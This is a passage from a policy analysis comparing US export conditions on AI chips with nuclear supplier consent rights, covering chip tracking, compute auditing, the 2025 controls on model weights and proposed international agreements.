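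The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no equivalent of the nuclear right of return, and has been reluctant even to make holders switch off chips they should not have received. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, it told genuine data-centre operators who otherwise follow the rules that they need not stop using their chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). According to Hogan Lovells, this covers chips that arrived without a valid licence and lasts until further notice. The guidance probably spared innocent operators heavy losses, but it also lets a recipient benefit from a breach for as long as the chips remain useful.

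Under the November rule, BIS also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and will consider restricting imports from them, requiring new licences for chips, and lowering their standing in the US export control system. It may also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving exports. All of these measures are discretionary, whereas the 1978 nuclear cut-off applies by default. The rule also exposes governments to penalties for failing to police conditions they never accepted, which may make them less willing to help.

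The legal basis for conditions on chip exports is less settled than that for nuclear consent rights, which rest on signed agreements. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about whether earlier data-centre arrangements were legal "contestable". Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would add control over rented computing power to the statute and remove much of that doubt.

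### Deals between governments

The United States has relied more on diplomacy in the Gulf. When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones, including protections against diversion of US technology. It also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the department has published few details about them.

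These arrangements combine a government's general promise with specific terms for one company. They are quicker to conclude than a nuclear cooperation agreement, and Congress has no set period in which to object. But every buyer can bargain for its own terms, and a later administration can rewrite them. The investment pledges also serve a commercial purpose largely unrelated to controlling chips, which could make officials slower to punish a breach.

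Under a draft rule that circulated in early 2026, the Commerce Department would have sought security assurances from the buyer's government, or investment in American data centres, for any order of about 200,000 chips or more. The department withdrew the draft in March. The rule would have brought chip exports closer to the Section 123 model, but only for a few very large projects. A data centre with 100,000 chips can train a very capable model, so a threshold based on the size of one order would have left out important buyers.

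### Two proposed agreements

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). It resembles Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars suppliers from providing nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Under Belfield's agreement, a country could not import advanced chips unless an international AI agency had certified that country's regulation of the most capable AI systems.

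The condition therefore mainly concerns the buyer's country and its laws. National regulators might require companies to assess the risks of a training run in advance, protect their models from theft, report how they use large data centres and share the results of safety tests. The international agency would check that they did so. Belfield would build the chip agreement in stages, starting with a registry and a unique identity for each advanced chip, then adding records of custody and random audits. Later stages would add hardware features to the chips and use the agreement to reinforce the agency's monitoring.

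This would fill the largest gap in current US practice, which is that a buyer's government seldom has any obligations to Washington. But it would need an inspectorate that does not exist. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and concedes that the case for them weakens if developers learn to make advanced models with much less computing power or train them across many scattered sites.

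Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the strictest terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains their draft treaty to halt development of AI much more capable than humans, which the institute regards as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead a coalition to control exports of AI chips and the inputs for making them, locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory.

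Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Any larger group of chips could therefore be lawfully transferred only to such a facility. This is similar to the US right to approve where a partner stores plutonium. The limit is roughly a fiftieth of the November rule's threshold because the two have different aims. BIS wants to keep large amounts of computing power from companies in particular countries, while the treaty would require even American and Chinese companies to get approval for training runs above a modest size and would prohibit the largest runs.

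Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. But their scheme shows how much a condition changes when the supplier accepts it too, since Washington could hardly persuade China to help track chips under a rule designed to keep them from Chinese companies.

### Leverage and rival suppliers

Opponents argue that strict terms offend friendly governments and send buyers to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. The United States would then lose both the sale and any influence over how the buyer uses its chips. Supporters of the 2026 Saudi nuclear agreement made much the same case about Russian and Chinese reactors.

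Conditions that partner countries resent may not outlast the government that wrote them, and the fate of an earlier chip rule lends this some support. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. Industry and several partner governments protested. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed it in November 2026, along with a control on trained AI models.

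Advocates of conditions reply that buyers badly want the best chips and have few places to get them. According to Belfield, each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Access to the chips could therefore persuade governments to accept oversight that they would otherwise refuse.

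Recent market evidence mostly supports the reply. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that black-market prices for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips have risen to $2.8 million. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Chinese buyers have the easiest access to Huawei's chips and the strongest political reasons to use them, so their willingness to pay such prices suggests that the alternatives are still a poor substitute. The figures also show that refusing a licence has often failed to keep the chips out of China.

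Suppliers and lenders have responded quickly to the risk of losing access. According to Downing, Nvidia had imposed a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips abroad before the November rule appeared. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has since told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new list. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended related loans. These responses are strong evidence of leverage over companies, but they also support the critics, because a halt to all shipments punishes Malaysian and Thai buyers who have no Chinese customers.

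The Gulf states offer a more direct comparison with nuclear trade. Saudi Arabia avoided both the ban on enrichment and the Additional Protocol in its nuclear agreement, yet Humain accepted security and reporting requirements to get American chips. The chip terms may well be lighter, so the comparison proves little about how strict Washington could make its conditions. But it does suggest that buyers will accept some lasting conditions when the product is good enough.

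Strict conditions on the newest chips therefore seem justified while American designs remain clearly ahead. The case is weaker for older or slower chips, where a Chinese product might do nearly as well and a licence requirement mainly causes delay. The United States will also lose leverage as Chinese manufacturers improve, so it has reason to obtain promises from governments now. Nuclear suppliers that wrote their terms into agreements kept their legal rights over material already delivered, even after other sellers entered the market.

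## What can be followed after a chip is sold

A condition on exported chips works only if someone can check whether the buyer is complying. A flag like the nuclear obligation code could follow the chip, the hours of computing it supplies, or the models trained on it. The chip is the easiest to follow and the model is the hardest, although governments are usually worried about the model.

### The chip

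Unlike atoms of uranium, chips have serial numbers, and advanced AI chips also contain a unique cryptographic key, a secret number built into the hardware. A remote computer can verify a chip's identity by sending it a random number, because only the chip with the right key can produce the right reply. A flag can therefore stay with one chip for its whole life, without the pools or book exchanges used for nuclear material.

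A register would have to list each chip's serial number, owner and approved site, and holders would have to report every sale, move and failure. BIS has no such register. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS's licence applications and export filings give total shipments but do not show what a site holds today. GAO found much the same gap in 2011 for American nuclear material abroad.

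Serial numbers alone are also weak evidence. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Inspectors would probably have exposed the replicas if they had tested whether a sample of the chips held the right cryptographic keys.

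Avellar and Grunewald compare ten checks that BIS, exporters or private auditors could introduce within about a year. They rated the checks using their own judgement rather than tests.

| Checks | Method | Readiness | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Sellers can forge documents |
| Location | On-site inspection | Established | High | High cost |
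| Location | Fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | AI can fake the video |
| Location | Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | AI can fake the video |
| Location | Recall of randomly chosen chips | New | High | Needs a register of chips |
| Location | Timing a chip's replies | New | High | Works only once chips are running |
| User | Deeper customer checks | Established | Medium | Stop at the sale |
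| User | Audits of customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Exporters may leave customers out |
| Use | Comparing declared use with line of business | Relatively established | Low | Front companies |
| Use | Audits of computing supplied | New | Medium | Customers can split work between providers |

Timing a chip's replies can show the farthest away it could be, because signals travel at a limited speed. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers over fibre within 10 milliseconds, there and back, is at most 1,000 km away. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a roundabout network route also causes delay. If the system allows for ordinary internet delays, a smuggler with a fast private line might make a distant chip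 look closer. A smuggler who took over one of the trusted servers could fake the measurement.

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A basic version already works on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version for its newer Blackwell chips. But the method cannot find chips that are in transit or in a warehouse.

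In a random recall, BIS would pick serial numbers and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Suppose a Malaysian company with 4,000 H100s has secretly sold 400 of them. A recall of 20 chips would include at least one missing chip about 88 per cent of the time. If the company has sold only 40, the chance falls to about 18 per cent, so small diversions would often go undetected. The burden on honest holders is light because operators already remove some chips for repair or replacement. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that the operator replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year because of faults.

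In a customer check before the sale, the exporter records the buyer's owners, directors, sites and intended use, and compares the names with US blacklists. The check can expose a shell company, but it cannot show what happens afterwards. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for a reseller's diversion unless they had "knowledge" of it. BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind" by avoiding awkward information, but there are many small resellers between the manufacturer and the final holder.

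The most practical combination is probably to time replies continuously and send inspectors where the results look wrong. BIS has too few staff to visit many sites itself. Private auditors could do much of the work, but the United States has no system for accrediting them.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering making some of this compulsory. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable".

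The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. Both location signals and "periodic on-site audits" would qualify. Rehman, a blogger, argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, because a holder who can predict a visit can prepare for it. The wording also seems to leave out chips that are already abroad and do not move.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The working H100 prototype makes the association's objection hard to sustain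 for basic location checks, though it does not show that those checks would withstand a determined smuggler.

The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. In November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three export-control bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, but its final terms depend on the text that the two houses adopt.

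### Computing time

A person must physically have spent fuel to get the plutonium in it, but can use a chip's computing power remotely with only an account and a network connection. A Malaysian data centre can therefore keep every chip in its approved building, and pass every location check, while its customer changes from a local bank to a Beijing AI company.

A flag on computing time would have to record each customer's chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour), the dates of use, and the customer's ultimate parent company. Data centres already collect most of this for billing, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such records as ready to use. But each provider sees only its own customers, and a company that owns its chips has no outside provider to report on it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs, as banks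 do to detect fraud.

The proposed audits would use the records to calculate the number of arithmetic operations, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use, and the running time. Providers would report each customer's total twice a year. That is too infrequent for timely warning, because a customer could start and finish a 90-day run between reports.

Billing records show how much computing a customer used, but not what for. Software can infer the likely purpose from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 jobs were AI training and the error rate were 5 per cent for both training and other jobs, the software would catch 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 others.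 Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. It would also do little to police the exemption for recommender systems in the November 2026 rule, because companies train recommender systems too.

Electricity use is a cruder signal. Like infrared images of heat, it can reveal a large undeclared data centre, but climate simulations and financial modelling also use a lot of power.

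Hardware guarantees would put the check inside the chip. One design spreads 10,000 security circuits across it, each of which uses up part of a licensed allowance as the chip works. The circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. A cheaper option would adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but engineers built those for debugging, and an operator could probably tamper with them.

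These designs could give an outsider a trustworthy count of operations and stop a chip that exceeded its licence, but they would not reveal what the work was for. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. For now, outsiders can see only as much about computing time as the data centre's owner allows.

### The trained model

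Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips of equal performance, 2,500 of which carry a supplier's flag. The run takes 21.6 million chip-hours (10,000 × 90 × 24), and the flagged chips supply 5.4 million of them. Under the nuclear rule of proportionality, the supplier's conditions would cover a quarter of the output.

A reactor operator can store a quarter of its plutonium separately, but no quarter of a model corresponds to the flagged chips, because the chips repeatedly combine their results as they adjust the weights, the numbers that make up the model. A model can also be copied in full while the original stays in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, whereas removing 5 kg of plutonium leaves the store 5 kg short.

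A supplier could instead claim the whole model if any flagged chip was used to train it. Nuclear suppliers do something similar when they claim all the plutonium from a reactor they sold. But a single flagged chip would contribute 0.01 per cent of this run and still give its supplier a veto over the model. Two suppliers could also each claim the whole model. Developers would have good reason to keep flagged chips out of important work, or to buy from a supplier that made no such claim.

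A threshold would remove trivial claims, but developers could plan around it. A 25 per cent threshold would cover the example model, but adding 100 unflagged chips would lower the share to 24.8 per cent and exempt it. To calculate the share, the supplier would also need records for the 7,500 chips it did not sell. If the chips differed in speed, it would have to count operations instead of hours.

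The third option is to control access to the chips and make no claim on models, as the November 2026 rule does. Nobody then has to trace copies of a model, but the supplier loses most of its power when the training run ends. If it discovers a breach on day 91, it can refuse further sales, though the developer keeps the model.

For most models, making no claim seems the best rule, because the other two rules create rights that suppliers could rarely check. The argument for claiming the whole model is stronger for the few models that need tens of thousands of the best chips, because the supplier can more plausibly say that its chips made the model possible.

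### The 2025 control on model weights

The United States wrote a claim of this kind into the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence to export a model's weights if the developer kept them private and training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies from the United States and 18 partners could generally receive the weights without a licence if they stored them securely. BIS would normally refuse licences for exports to anyone else.

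The threshold was about double the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The example run would have fallen well short of it. If the 10,000 chips were H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The developer would have needed roughly 32,500 H100s to reach the threshold in that time.

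For weights made outside the United States, the legal claim did rest on the chips. The unofficial copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) covers such weights when they are "produced by a complete plant or 'major component' of a plant" that is itself a controlled chip or computer. The rule therefore treated a data centre as a factory and the model as its product. It set no minimum share of controlled chips, so it was close to the any-flagged-chip rule, although a developer might have argued that a handful of chips was not a "major component".

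In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn concluded that few closed models above the threshold would fall outside the claim, because nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology. But the firm also questioned whether foreign developers would learn of the claim or submit to it, and whether BIS could enforce it.

The rule's 25 per cent tests compared the amount of new training with the old, regardless of which chips were used. The main test dealt with closed models built on open ones, whose weights anyone can download. According to Perkins Coie, the control applied if the added training exceeded 25 per cent of the total or 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher. A company that took an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and added 10²⁵ would have stayed outside the control. If it had added 2 × 10²⁶, it would have exceeded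 the threshold and needed a licence to export the resulting model.

A separate 25 per cent limit applied to data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance. Outside the partner countries, they needed permission to train a controlled model, but not to fine-tune one (adjust it with further training) if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used in the original training. The weights remained controlled after fine-tuning. For foreign-made weights, AGORA's text expressly includes further trained or compressed models.

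Publishing a model ended the control on it, because the rule exempted open models. The exemption protected open research, but it also let a developer remove the restrictions by releasing the model to everyone. A holder of plutonium has no similar way to cancel a supplier's conditions.

BIS never enforced the rule, which according to GAO had a compliance date of 15 May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it, including the classification for model weights. In June 2026 the US government had separately demanded licences for models made by the American developer Anthropic.

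### Lifespan, inspectors and forbidden uses

The main plutonium isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones appear. This short life helps the supplier enforce its conditions, because buyers soon return for new chips and it can refuse those who broke the terms, though it may make conditions that last for decades seem pointless. The main difficulty is enforcing the terms quickly enough. US teams often took five years or more to revisit failing nuclear sites, and a similar delay could take up most of a chip's useful life. A model can also remain in use long after its owner has scrapped the chips used to train it.

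Computing has no equivalent of the IAEA, with inspectors whom governments have agreed to admit. Belfield's proposed agency would fill that role, and private auditors could start sooner. The lack of an inspectorate matters more for finding undeclared data centres than for tracking the flags, since nuclear suppliers keep their own records of obligations. Even the IAEA missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s, when it relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, and it later began to assess a country's nuclear activity as a whole. Ansari argues that chip monitoring needs only to make tampering evident, which is the standard IAEA verification aims for. That is more realistic than making hardware nobody can break, but it still requires someone to check the seals.

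Forbidden uses are also harder to define for AI chips. The 1978 ban on "any nuclear explosive device" left little room for argument, but the same AI model can help a bank write software and an army find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. Drafters can avoid this problem by basing rules on things they can count or look up, such as the number of operations or the location of a customer's headquarters. These substitutes miss some of the worst cases. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some weapons-related work may not need exceptional amounts of computing, so a determined government could do it with domestic or smuggled chips. Limits on computing also go out of date. The computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that pace continued, a limit set at today's largest training run would be a sixteenth of the largest run two years later.
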